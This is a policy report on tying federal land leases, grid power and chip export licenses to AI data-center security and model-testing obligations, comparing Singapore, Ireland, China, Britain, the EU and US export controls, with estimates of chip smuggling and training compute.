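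Emergency rules in Texas and the Southwest Power Pool already provide for cutting power to large customers, so a cut is technically feasible. Grid operators would want to make it gradually, because suddenly losing a gigawatt of demand can destabilize the grid. At the Southwest Power Pool's limit of 20 megawatts a minute, shutting down a one-gigawatt data center would take 50 minutes.

But an emergency power cut is a poor template for a penalty. It usually lasts hours, so a company can wait it out or run its generators. A penalty might have to last weeks, but a site with its own power plant, like the one planned for Paducah, would be barely affected. A power cut also can't target a particular AI model. The operator decides which servers to turn off, and it would presumably keep the disputed model running and first shut down its least valuable work or a smaller tenant's.

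### Can a later government change the terms?

A president can quickly revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's, but a signed lease binds both sides. *Mobil Oil v. United States* shows what that commitment can cost the government. Mobil and Marathon had paid the government about $156 million for leases off the coast of North Carolina. The leases gave them the right to seek further permissions under agreed rules, but did not guarantee that they could drill. Congress then passed the Outer Banks Protection Act, and the government delayed approval of the companies' exploration plan because of it, as ELR's *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing SE, Inc. v. United States* (2000) explains.

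The U.S. Supreme Court (2000) held that the government had broken its promise and had to return the companies' money. North Carolina had objected to the drilling, so the companies might never have received permission, but the Court didn't think that mattered because the government had sold them a fair chance under one set of rules and then changed the rules. The Federal Circuit later upheld awards of about $78.2 million to each company and rejected the argument that the government should pay less because the leases had lost value.

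An AI tenant could make a similar claim if Congress added a testing duty for companies on federal land after they had signed. Its losses would be much larger, because it would have spent its money on the building rather than on an upfront payment. A testing law that covered every frontier developer would be safer for the government, which generally owes nothing when a law that applies to the public at large happens to make its own contracts harder to perform.

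A lease protects the company against stricter rules better than it protects the public against weaker ones, because the government can drop a duty without penalty. If a new administration dislikes model evaluations, it can waive them, and the tenant is very unlikely to sue.

A lease can provide for stricter rules by having the tenant accept them in advance. The oil leases did this for some future regulations, but not for new statutes like the one that caused the dispute. The Texas Tech lease is broader and requires Fermi to obey "all present and future laws" that apply to the site and the project. That would probably cover a new AI law that applied to work at the site, but a technical standard isn't a law. To keep security rules current, a lease would have to name the standard and require the tenant to meet each new edition within, say, 180 days.

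The clause allowing new requirements has to be in the lease from the start, because once a lender has a mortgage on Fermi's lease, the landlord can't amend the mortgaged part without the lender's consent, and a bank has little reason to agree to new duties. A tenant will want limits in return, such as a cap on the yearly cost of new requirements and a neutral expert to settle disputes. These limits seem reasonable, given that the Defense Department has already tried to use its leverage over Anthropic for purposes other than safety.

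### When the agency does nothing

The agency may not want to enforce the lease. The Energy Department's main aim at Oak Ridge was to build computing capacity quickly, and an official who announces a breach also reveals that the project is in trouble.

Personal interests can also weaken enforcement. Records show that Cody Campbell, the chair of Texas Tech's board, pressed Fermi's former chief executive for a controlling role and for a contract for Campbell's oil and gas company, worth millions of dollars in stock options (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas Tech chair pushed Fermi data center for lucrative deals*). This doesn't prove that Texas Tech has overlooked any breach, but a landlord whose leaders want business from a tenant is badly placed to punish it. A federal lease should bar such dealings outright.

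Outsiders could do little if an agency chose not to enforce the terms. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The public usually can't sue the tenant either. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had allegedly charged public clinics more than their agreements with the government allowed, and the Court held that the clinics' county couldn't sue to enforce those agreements. The Texas Tech lease has a section headed "No Third-Party Beneficiaries", a standard way to keep outsiders from suing.

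Employees might be able to sue under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a company knowingly lies to avoid paying money it owes. If our company had falsely certified that CAISI tested its model, and so avoided the daily charge, an engineer who knew the truth could probably sue and keep part of the money recovered. The act wouldn't cover a company that openly refused to comply, because it wouldn't have lied.

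Congress could also give agencies a "mandate to enforce", as the AI Now Institute proposes, which would make inaction easier to challenge in court. An AI leasing law could copy the Clean Water Act, which lets citizens sue a polluter directly if officials haven't acted. A plaintiff would still have to show that the refused test harmed them, which is hard before anything has gone wrong. Requiring the bank that holds the deposit to pay out a daily charge unless CAISI confirms access would avoid much of this difficulty, because the charge would start automatically and an official would have to act to stop it.

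## How have other countries tied data-center power to obligations?

Singapore and Ireland have made data-center developers accept demanding terms in return for electricity, but those terms cover energy and the local economy, not AI models. Britain and some Chinese provinces mainly use cheap power or quick access to it to attract the data centers they want. The European Union offers money and places its AI safety duties directly on AI developers.

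| | How scarce was access? | What did government ask for? | How did companies respond? | Did the deal cover AI security or model safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Singapore** | No new sites from 2019 to 2022, then 280 MW in two rounds | Efficiency, green power and economic contributions | More than 20 bids in each round | No, but a separate law sets general security duties |
| **Ireland** | Very few new connections from 2021 to 2025 | Matching generation and new renewable power | Plans for gas-powered sites, and complaints about delay | No |
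| **China** | Power was plentiful in the provinces concerned | Chinese-made chips | No reliable count | None reported |
| **Britain** | Long waits for the grid | Very large sites with local benefits | Four zones named by the end of 2025 | No |
| **European Union** | Public money for up to five large sites | Private investment alongside public funds | 76 expressions of interest | No, but the AI Act covers both |

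### Singapore's competition

Singapore paused new data centers in 2019 because they were straining its supply of land and energy. After lifting the pause in 2022, it began awarding capacity by competition. The Economic Development Board (EDB) and IMDA, the digital regulator, received more than 20 proposals in the first round. They provisionally gave about 80 megawatts to four bidders, including Microsoft and a consortium that included ByteDance, TikTok's owner, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023).

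The agencies hoped to allocate more within 12 to 18 months, but they didn't open the second round until December 2025, more than 28 months later. EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) asked bidders to strengthen Singapore as a technology hub, benefit its economy beyond the building itself, and use resources efficiently. The main numerical requirements were that at least half the power come from listed green sources, such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels on walls, and that the site achieve a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 or better at full load. PUE is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a site with 50 megawatts of equipment could draw at most 62.5 megawatts.

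In August 2026 four data center companies won 50 megawatts each. All promised to exceed the green-power minimum, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second Data Centre* (2026).

It is too early to know whether they can keep that promise. *Singapore's new data centres must use renewables* (Pillai, 2026) points to uncertain prices and supply bottlenecks for clean energy. Even the first round has been slow to produce results. According to *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* (Koh, 2026), Equinix, which won capacity in both rounds, expected to open its first-round site by the end of 2026, more than three years after the award.

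Singapore's Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026. MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), from the digital ministry, explains that the government can enforce the promises companies make to win capacity by making them license conditions. Under the ministry's July draft, IMDA could fine a company or suspend or revoke its license, according to MDDI's *Public Consultation on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026). An American agency could do the same by writing a bidder's security plan into the lease terms.

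The new law also requires security measures and incident reports from data centers that serve other companies and have at least 10 megawatts of computing equipment. These duties don't depend on winning a competition, and their purpose is to keep services running. One of the incidents behind the bill was a cooling failure in October 2023 that disrupted banking for more than 12 hours and caused 2.5 million failed transactions. Theft of model weights falls outside that purpose because it doesn't interrupt service.

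Data centers that a company uses only internally don't need the security license. A developer that trained its models in its own building might therefore need only the efficiency license, which applies from 3 megawatts. IMDA is still writing the detailed rules, so it could add protection for model weights at the sites the security license covers.

### Ireland's generation duty

Data centers put more pressure on Ireland's grid than on almost any other. Their share of national electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, according to the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). The grid operator, EirGrid, expects that share to reach 31% by 2034.

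In November 2021 the regulator told grid operators to offer data centers connections only when doing so was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The regulator denied imposing a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry concludes in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* that the strict criteria had the effect of one.

In December 2025 the regulator replaced them with clearer conditions for connecting to the grid. A new data center must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, equal to the most power it may draw from the grid, and offer it to the wholesale market. It must also cover at least 80% of its annual demand with new renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists both requirements for sites above 10 MVA (roughly 10 megawatts).

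Suppose a 100-megawatt data center runs at 70% of its capacity on average. It needs 100 megawatts of generation or storage, plus about 190 megawatts of wind turbines if they average 30% of their maximum output. This requirement is easier to meet than the clean-power term in Biden's order, because the renewable supply has to match demand over a year rather than every hour. The developer also has six years to get the renewable projects running, so it can start on gas.

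The generation duty has probably moved some of the shortage from the electricity grid to the gas network. The regulator calculated that 17 planned data centers would need as much gas as 2.6 million homes and warned that supplies could fall short in extreme cold. Data centers that accept possible interruptions will get cheaper gas, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026).

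Three environmental groups have challenged the policy in the High Court, which began hearing the case in November 2026. The regulator's lawyers argued that its primary role is to protect the security of the electricity supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). A regulator with that role would find it about as hard as FERC would to justify a duty to test AI models.

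Evidence on whether companies will comply or leave is still thin. Irish data centers used 10% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres account for almost one quarter of Irish electricity usage* (2026), but that growth must have come from sites with older connection agreements because the new policy arrived only in December. In October 2026, a lobbyist was still complaining about government policy, and grid delays were discouraging developers from investing, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026).

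### Cheap power in China and Britain

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering to cut data centers' electricity bills by up to half if they used Chinese chips. Sites using Nvidia's chips didn't qualify. Chinese companies had complained that domestic chips used 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, to do the same work. At half price, a site that used 50% more electricity would still pay 25% less than a site doing the same work with H20s at full price.

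An inspector can check this condition by looking at the chips, but it promotes domestic industry and is unrelated to model safety. The discount's effect is also hard to isolate. The same month, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to stop using foreign AI chips, which would have pushed some operators to switch even without the discount.

Britain's AI Growth Zones, which the government announced in January 2025, offer large data centers help with planning and grid connections. The government looked for sites that could reach at least 500 megawatts. By the end of 2025 it had named zones in Oxfordshire, north-east England, north Wales and south Wales. It also promised electricity discounts from April 2027, worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland. A 500-megawatt site there, running at 70% of capacity, would save about £74 million a year.

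The UK government has gained more power over who gets connected to the grid. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 gives ministers and the energy regulator, Ofgem, streamlined powers to change grid rules and connection arrangements until December 2028, according to CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026).

Britain already has a government body that tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute, which would make it an obvious place to trade power for model testing. But developers give the institute access voluntarily, and the published offer for the AI Growth Zones did not require it, so a company could take the electricity discount and refuse the tests.

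### Europe's gigafactories

The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in 2025 to support up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Each would need around 430 megawatts if it used Nvidia's current GPUs. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building them. In January 2026 EU governments changed the rules of the EU's supercomputing body so it could support the gigafactories.

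The scarce benefit here is public money. It matters less to the richest AI companies than to smaller European ones, because companies that can pay for their own chips don't have to compete for it.

The EU regulates data centers without offering power in exchange. Under a 2023 directive on energy efficiency, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report figures such as their energy and water use. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack. The AI Act's duties cover a model sold in Europe even if the company trained it in Texas, so the EU can impose them without controlling the developer's electricity.

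### Choosing the best applicants

Singapore provides the best evidence that a government can ration power by merit. It received more than five applications for every award in 2026, so it could reject bidders that offered too little, and the winners offered more than the minimum. Ireland instead sets conditions for each applicant and considers whether the local grid has room, so it has less reason to reward a company for exceeding those conditions.

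But a bidder who exaggerates what it will deliver may beat an honest one, and the government may not find out for years. Singapore also judges proposals "holistically" across its three aims and doesn't publish a fixed weight for each. If it added AI safety as a fourth aim, a bidder with weak safety plans could still win by promising more research jobs.

The landlord-tenant problem arises here too, because the 2026 winners mainly rent space and services to other companies. The government would have to require the winners to get their tenants to agree in advance to model testing, or reserve some capacity for AI developers that applied directly.

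The amounts of power are also small for frontier AI. Fifty megawatts can run about 12,000 of Nvidia's current GPUs, and the whole 2026 award was less than a fifth of what the computing equipment at Amazon's New Carlisle site draws. Singapore has therefore not shown that companies would accept similar terms for a data center meant to train the most capable models.

### Why efficiency is easier to require than safety

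An inspector can calculate PUE from two electricity meters. Singapore's digital ministry told parliament in March 2026 that it assesses applicants using internationally recognized metrics such as PUE (MDDI, 2026). But PUE can mislead. If an operator moves cooling fans from the building into the servers, the fans' electricity counts as computing, and the score improves even though the operator saves no energy. Model safety has no measure, even an imperfect one, that experts would accept as a single pass mark.

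Timing further weakens the comparison between efficiency and safety obligations. An engineer can estimate a building's efficiency from its design, before construction. A company bidding for power in 2026 might use the site to train a model in 2029, and nobody can test that model at the time of the bid. The company could promise to submit the model for testing, but it could not guarantee that the model would pass.

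Efficiency also lowers a company's own bills. For a site with 50 megawatts of computing equipment running all year, improving PUE from 1.4 to 1.25 saves 65,700 megawatt-hours, worth about $5.5 million at the US electricity price Epoch AI assumes. A safety test, by contrast, can delay a release and cost the company money, so the company has more reason to look for a way around a safety duty than an efficiency target.

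Security measures are a closer match for a competition like Singapore's. A government could score each security design before awarding the power and inspect the site afterward, without first deciding how safe a model has to be.

### Does a small territory have more leverage?

In Singapore, the same government awards data-center capacity and controls much of the land. The 2026 winners must all build on Jurong Island, where JTC, the state's industrial landlord, is developing a data center park. A developer that dislikes the terms can't look for easier ones elsewhere in the country. Ireland has a single national electricity regulator, so developers there can't choose between competing regimes either.

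A single authority makes the terms harder to avoid inside the country, but companies can still build elsewhere. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that two members of parliament asked during Singapore's debate on the bill whether the new rules would send investment to regional rivals. The concern was reasonable, since Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait, became one of Asia's fastest-growing data center markets after Singapore's pause. Rivals can also tighten their own rules, as Thailand did in 2026 when it froze approvals for new projects.

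Companies accept Singapore's terms partly because they want to be near customers there. Equinix's managing director for Singapore told Koh that cloud and AI services typically need secure infrastructure close to the businesses that use them. Training a model doesn't require being near customers, so a frontier model developer could go to Johor more easily than a company that processes payments for Singapore's banks could.

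A nationwide U.S. condition would be harder to avoid than one set by Singapore or the Tennessee Valley Authority, because a developer would have to move abroad, away from much of its existing infrastructure.

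## Do power and land give as much leverage as chip export controls?

Chip export controls give the US government far more leverage over foreign AI developers than power and land do. But export controls give it almost no leverage over a company building a data center in Texas or Ohio, which needs no export license to buy chips. Power and land provide less leverage overall, but the government can use them to influence American developers, whom export controls mostly don't affect.

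### How chip controls work

An export control requires a seller to get a government license before sending certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a license and who gets one. BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later.

The controls work because few companies can make the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) puts Nvidia's share of the market for data center GPUs at over 90%. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the market for making the most advanced chips to other companies' designs. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. Each of these is a chokepoint, a stage of supply that few actors control and buyers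 can't easily avoid.

Most of these chips never pass through the United States. BIS controls them under its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools and software, so a chip made in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia can still need a US license.

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 10,000 GPUs today. The seller has to apply to BIS for a license, which BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. If the cloud company later wants to send the chips to China, it needs another license. If it sends them without one, BIS can cut it off from future American technology.

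### Chips in exchange for security

On January 13, 2025, the day before President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. The order offered federal land in return for security, and the rule offered chips abroad on much the same terms.

The AI diffusion rule barred chip sales to adversaries such as China and Russia, exempted 18 allies, and capped sales to about 120 other countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. A data center operator could avoid its host country's cap by becoming an approved user. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that approval required the operator to meet the FedRAMP High standards and adopt security measures specific to AI. BIS would also check the operator's owners, staff and supply chain.

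BIS also addressed the landlord-tenant problem. The owner of the chips had to apply and, if it couldn't vouch for everything itself, name the other companies that ran the building, guarded it or used the chips. BIS could then demand written assurances from those companies. At a site like Abilene, the assurances would have covered OpenAI as well as Oracle. Biden's order did not guarantee that coverage on federal land.

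The rule focused on theft and diversion more than on dangerous models. It added a control on exporting the weights of some advanced models, but the duties BIS lists for data centers don't include testing a model for dangerous abilities.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to comply with three paragraphs. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The law firm's later account mentions protests from industry and allied governments. The chip version of the trade lasted four months and the land version six, and neither tested whether companies would keep their promises.

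A smaller version survived in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Both companies accepted. They needed the chips and couldn't get them elsewhere, whereas the Energy Department had nothing comparable to offer at Oak Ridge.

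### Changing rules on China

US chip export policy toward China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted imports of the H20. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. Licensing followed in January 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes that month's developments as "mixed signals", because Congress was also becoming more interested in restricting China's cloud access to chips.

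*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November 2026. Chinese companies could get far more computing power by renting it. Renting restricted chips in a third country was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

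BIS moved to close that gap on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a seller now needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and restores earlier license requirements for groups of countries that include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

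"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Those chips would use about one megawatt in eight-chip servers that draw 10.2 kilowatts each. FERC's suggested threshold for a large load is 50 times that, and the threshold in Trump's permitting order is 100 times that.

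The rule also applies to data centers that already have their chips. Those providing significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". An operator that ignores the deadline can keep running its current chips but might be unable to buy the next generation.

Companies reacted within about two weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. No condition on American land or power has changed so many companies' plans so quickly, except perhaps the pause on grid connections in Texas.

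### How many chips get through?

Smugglers have evaded chip export controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, which would be about a third of China's computing capacity but only about 3% of the world's. The estimate ranges widely, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

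Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. The first method added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. Epoch assumed, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators had found about a quarter of the trade. The second method estimated sales on China's gray market from the number of sellers and the size of their deals. The first gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

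The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows why the chips are hard to track. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. Grunewald points out that Nvidia hasn't said how many it found there.

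Trade records are also consistent with chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Such gaps can have innocent causes, since countries record shipments differently and the figures include ordinary servers. But Nanos and colleagues calculate an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 for servers from Malaysia and Indonesia, far too high for ordinary ones. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) identifies other routes, including purchases by Chinese universities.

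Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At 2.1 kilowatts per chip, the figure for Abilene's first building, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate through 2025 was 466,000 chips, so the two estimates are compatible if smuggling continued through 2026.

Even with all this leakage, China has much less computing power than the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates, 2.7 million H100-equivalents from counting the supply of chips and 2.8 million from estimating the work they do. The first includes computing that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. By comparison, the main US cloud providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the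 cloud?*

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. At the low end, rentals matter about as much as smuggling. At the high end, Chinese companies use more American computing power than they have at home, and export controls have mainly changed where the chips are.

China can't yet replace the missing chips with its own. The Hudson Institute cites IFP's estimate that US production in 2026 will equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, has argued that China's largest chipmaker could produce tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. That figure is an upper limit, and the processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which China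 struggles to make in volume.

Nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without controls, and Beijing has turned some away. But Chinese buyers pay smugglers' markups for hundreds of thousands of chips, so they evidently can't get enough legally. The controls have limited how much computing China has, but they haven't kept the best chips out of the country.

### The levers compared

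Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated in supply. They rate it high on all four properties and don't rate data, algorithms or talent high on any.

Their argument treats chips and data centers together. If we separate the two, some of the leverage usually attributed to chips comes from power and land. The table also covers three properties that matter for bargaining: where a lever works, when it works, and whether the government can take back what it gave.

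| Property | Chip export controls | Power and land | Stronger lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable** | Chips are small and easy to hide until someone plugs in thousands of them | Satellites can see a large site and a meter can measure it | Power and land |
| **Quantifiable** | Number of chips and their rated speed | Megawatts, measured continuously | Chips for capacity, power for use |
| **Excludable** | A refused buyer must smuggle, rent or use worse chips | A refused developer can go to another state or generate its own power | Chips |
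| **Concentrated in supply** | One dominant designer and one dominant manufacturer | Thousands of utilities and landowners | Chips |
| **Territorial reach** | Buyers abroad | Sites at home | Depends on the developer |
| **Timing** | At each purchase, so again with each new generation | Mostly once, before construction | Chips |
| **Reversible** | A chip sold abroad rarely comes back | Government can cut power or end a lease, at a cost | Power and land |

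### Finding and measuring

A server worth $400,000 fits in a van, but 50,000 installed chips of the kind used at Abilene need about 105 megawatts, plus cooling, wherever they are. Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for detectability on properties of the site, such as the size of the buildings, the cooling equipment and the "complex permitting and power allocation process" that a large facility has to go through. These properties become more useful as sites grow. In early 2024 the paper described AI supercomputers as drawing up to dozens of megawatts, and the largest site now draws over a thousand.

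The advantage disappears at small sites. If a smuggler divides the 50,000 chips among 50 ordinary data centers, each needs about two megawatts and none looks unusual. Sastry and colleagues add that operators can conceal a data center underground or inside another industrial facility, and that finding a data center doesn't reveal which models it runs.

Counting chips is the better way to measure computing capacity, because an inspector who knows which model they are and how many there are can calculate their maximum speed. A power meter is better for checking whether the chips are in use.

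### Refusing access

A resource gives a government leverage only if the other side can't get it elsewhere. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to pay a smuggler, rent through a third country or use slower domestic chips. But an American developer that can't get a grid connection in Virginia can try Texas, or buy turbines and generate its own power, as xAI did.

Power equipment has a chokepoint, since three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines. But developers can use other kinds of generators, while advanced AI chips have no comparable substitute. Cheap electricity can even weaken chip controls, because developers can then afford to run less efficient chips. Some Chinese provinces have tried to make this possible with electricity discounts.

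Supporters of power conditions can reply that developers need a gigawatt at one site, soon, and that far fewer suppliers can provide that than can provide power in general. This is right while the turbine backlog lasts, but manufacturers are expanding to clear it. ASML's position in chipmaking equipment is harder to challenge, because ASML itself needed decades and billions of dollars to develop its machines.

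Once a chip is in use, control over power has some advantage over export controls. Sastry and colleagues observe that whoever physically holds a chip can exclude others from it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply. After a sale, the buyer holds the chip, not the government. But a utility can still cut off the site's power for as long as the site depends on the grid, if it has legal grounds.

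### Where and when each lever works

American companies need no export license for chips they use at home. The November rule also exempts buyers with American headquarters from the new licenses in the five added countries, although the exporter has to report the sales. Chip controls therefore have the least effect on the companies most likely to train the first model with a dangerous new ability.

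The gap even covers some foreign companies. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. A landlord or utility could stop that if it had the authority to ask who the customer was. The majority-ownership rule at Oak Ridge would have kept such a company from leasing the land, though perhaps not from renting computing power there.

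Outside the country, chip export controls give more leverage than land and power. Even if the United States denied land and power to every careless developer at home, it would not affect a developer in Shenzhen.

Critics also object that power conditions cover only new capacity, because a site that already has its connection needs nothing more from government. This limit matters less when the industry is growing fast. If total capacity doubled every year, today's sites would have only an eighth of it after three years. But the first large sites may be enough to train dangerous models in the meantime.

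Chip export controls give the government repeated leverage because a data center needs new chips every few years to stay competitive, while it keeps its grid connection for decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security can therefore threaten operators that already have their chips, as it did in November. To get similar leverage, a landlord would have to write continuing duties into the lease or make each expansion depend on the tenant's record.

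The government can change either policy in a day, but it keeps more control over a data center on federal land than over chips already exported. The 40,000 H200s in China will stay there even if BIS stops approving sales tomorrow. The government can still inspect a data center on its land, cut its power or end its lease, though the tenant could take its chips and models elsewhere.

### Using the levers together

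A chip license can carry conditions about the site where the chips will go. The Diffusion Rule set such conditions, and the Gulf approvals still do. Because the buyer has no good substitute for the chips, the license gives the government more leverage than control over the site alone, and tying the license to a site gives inspectors a place to visit.

Power records could also expose false orders before the chips leave the factory. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of those servers. Grunewald notes that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. Asking to see the company's power contract would probably have stopped the sale.

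BIS could make that question routine. Before approving a large order, it could require proof of a grid connection or power plant big enough to run the chips, and a few months later it could ask for the electricity bills. Fifty thousand installed chips should add about 105 megawatts to the load. A smuggler could show a real contract and divert the chips anyway, but BIS would see within months that the load was missing. By comparison, Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed came more than two years after Megaspeed began importing chips.

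American officials have no right to inspect a data center abroad, such as one in Malaysia, unless the owner or the government there agrees. The export license can require the owner to consent in advance, and a refusal would be a reason to deny the next order. Nvidia's experience suggests that these visits need care. It told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

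Chip licenses could also make it harder for US developers to avoid American power conditions by building abroad. A developer that built in the Emirates would need a license for the chips, so the Commerce Department could ask for the same security there as the Energy Department asks for on federal land. At present, though, the developer could build in Malaysia, where American buyers don't need the new license.

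The more pressing problem today is that security requirements can be stricter for American chips abroad than at home. G42 has to meet American security requirements for a cluster of 35,000 chips in Abu Dhabi, while an American company can install ten times as many in Texas without promising the federal government anything about the security of its model weights. Writing the same standard into federal leases would narrow the gap, but it wouldn't cover a developer that builds on private land and gets its power from its own turbines.

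Only a condition on domestic chip sales would reach that developer. Nearly everyone buys chips from the same few suppliers, so developers would find it very hard to avoid a rule that let Nvidia fill large American orders only for companies that met a security standard. Unlike power conditions, such a rule would have applied to xAI. It would need a new law, because export controls don't cover domestic sales. A Congress willing to pass one could impose the security duty on developers directly and use chip sales only to enforce it.

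Sastry and colleagues discuss a milder option, a registry that records who has AI chips and where. Comparing it with electricity records would show whether a site's registered chips matched its electricity use. They disagree with one another about which of the policies they describe are desirable, and they warn that concentrating control over computing also concentrates power. A government that could refuse a company both chips and electricity could demand a great deal of it, and the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic is a reason to take the warning seriously.

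### When training needs fewer chips

Both levers assume that powerful models need a great deal of computing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reasons to doubt how long that will hold. He wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

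A run of that size fits in a modest data center. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 H100s

Their servers would draw about 41 megawatts, which is below FERC's suggested threshold for a large load and well below the thresholds in Texas Senate Bill 6 and Trump's permitting order. By Epoch AI's central estimate, enough chips have been smuggled into China for 20 such runs at once, if their owners could connect them into large clusters.

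The numbers will shrink further. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year:

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for 90 days | Power for servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 41 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 14 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.5 MW |

After three years, the run is still above the November rule's threshold of 760 H100s, but it is far below every power threshold. Chip controls can cover training at that scale more easily than grid rules can, because BIS can count chips by the hundred, while a utility has no reason to study a 1.5-megawatt customer. But chip controls would also have to catch much smaller shipments, since 2,000 smuggled chips would be enough for the run.

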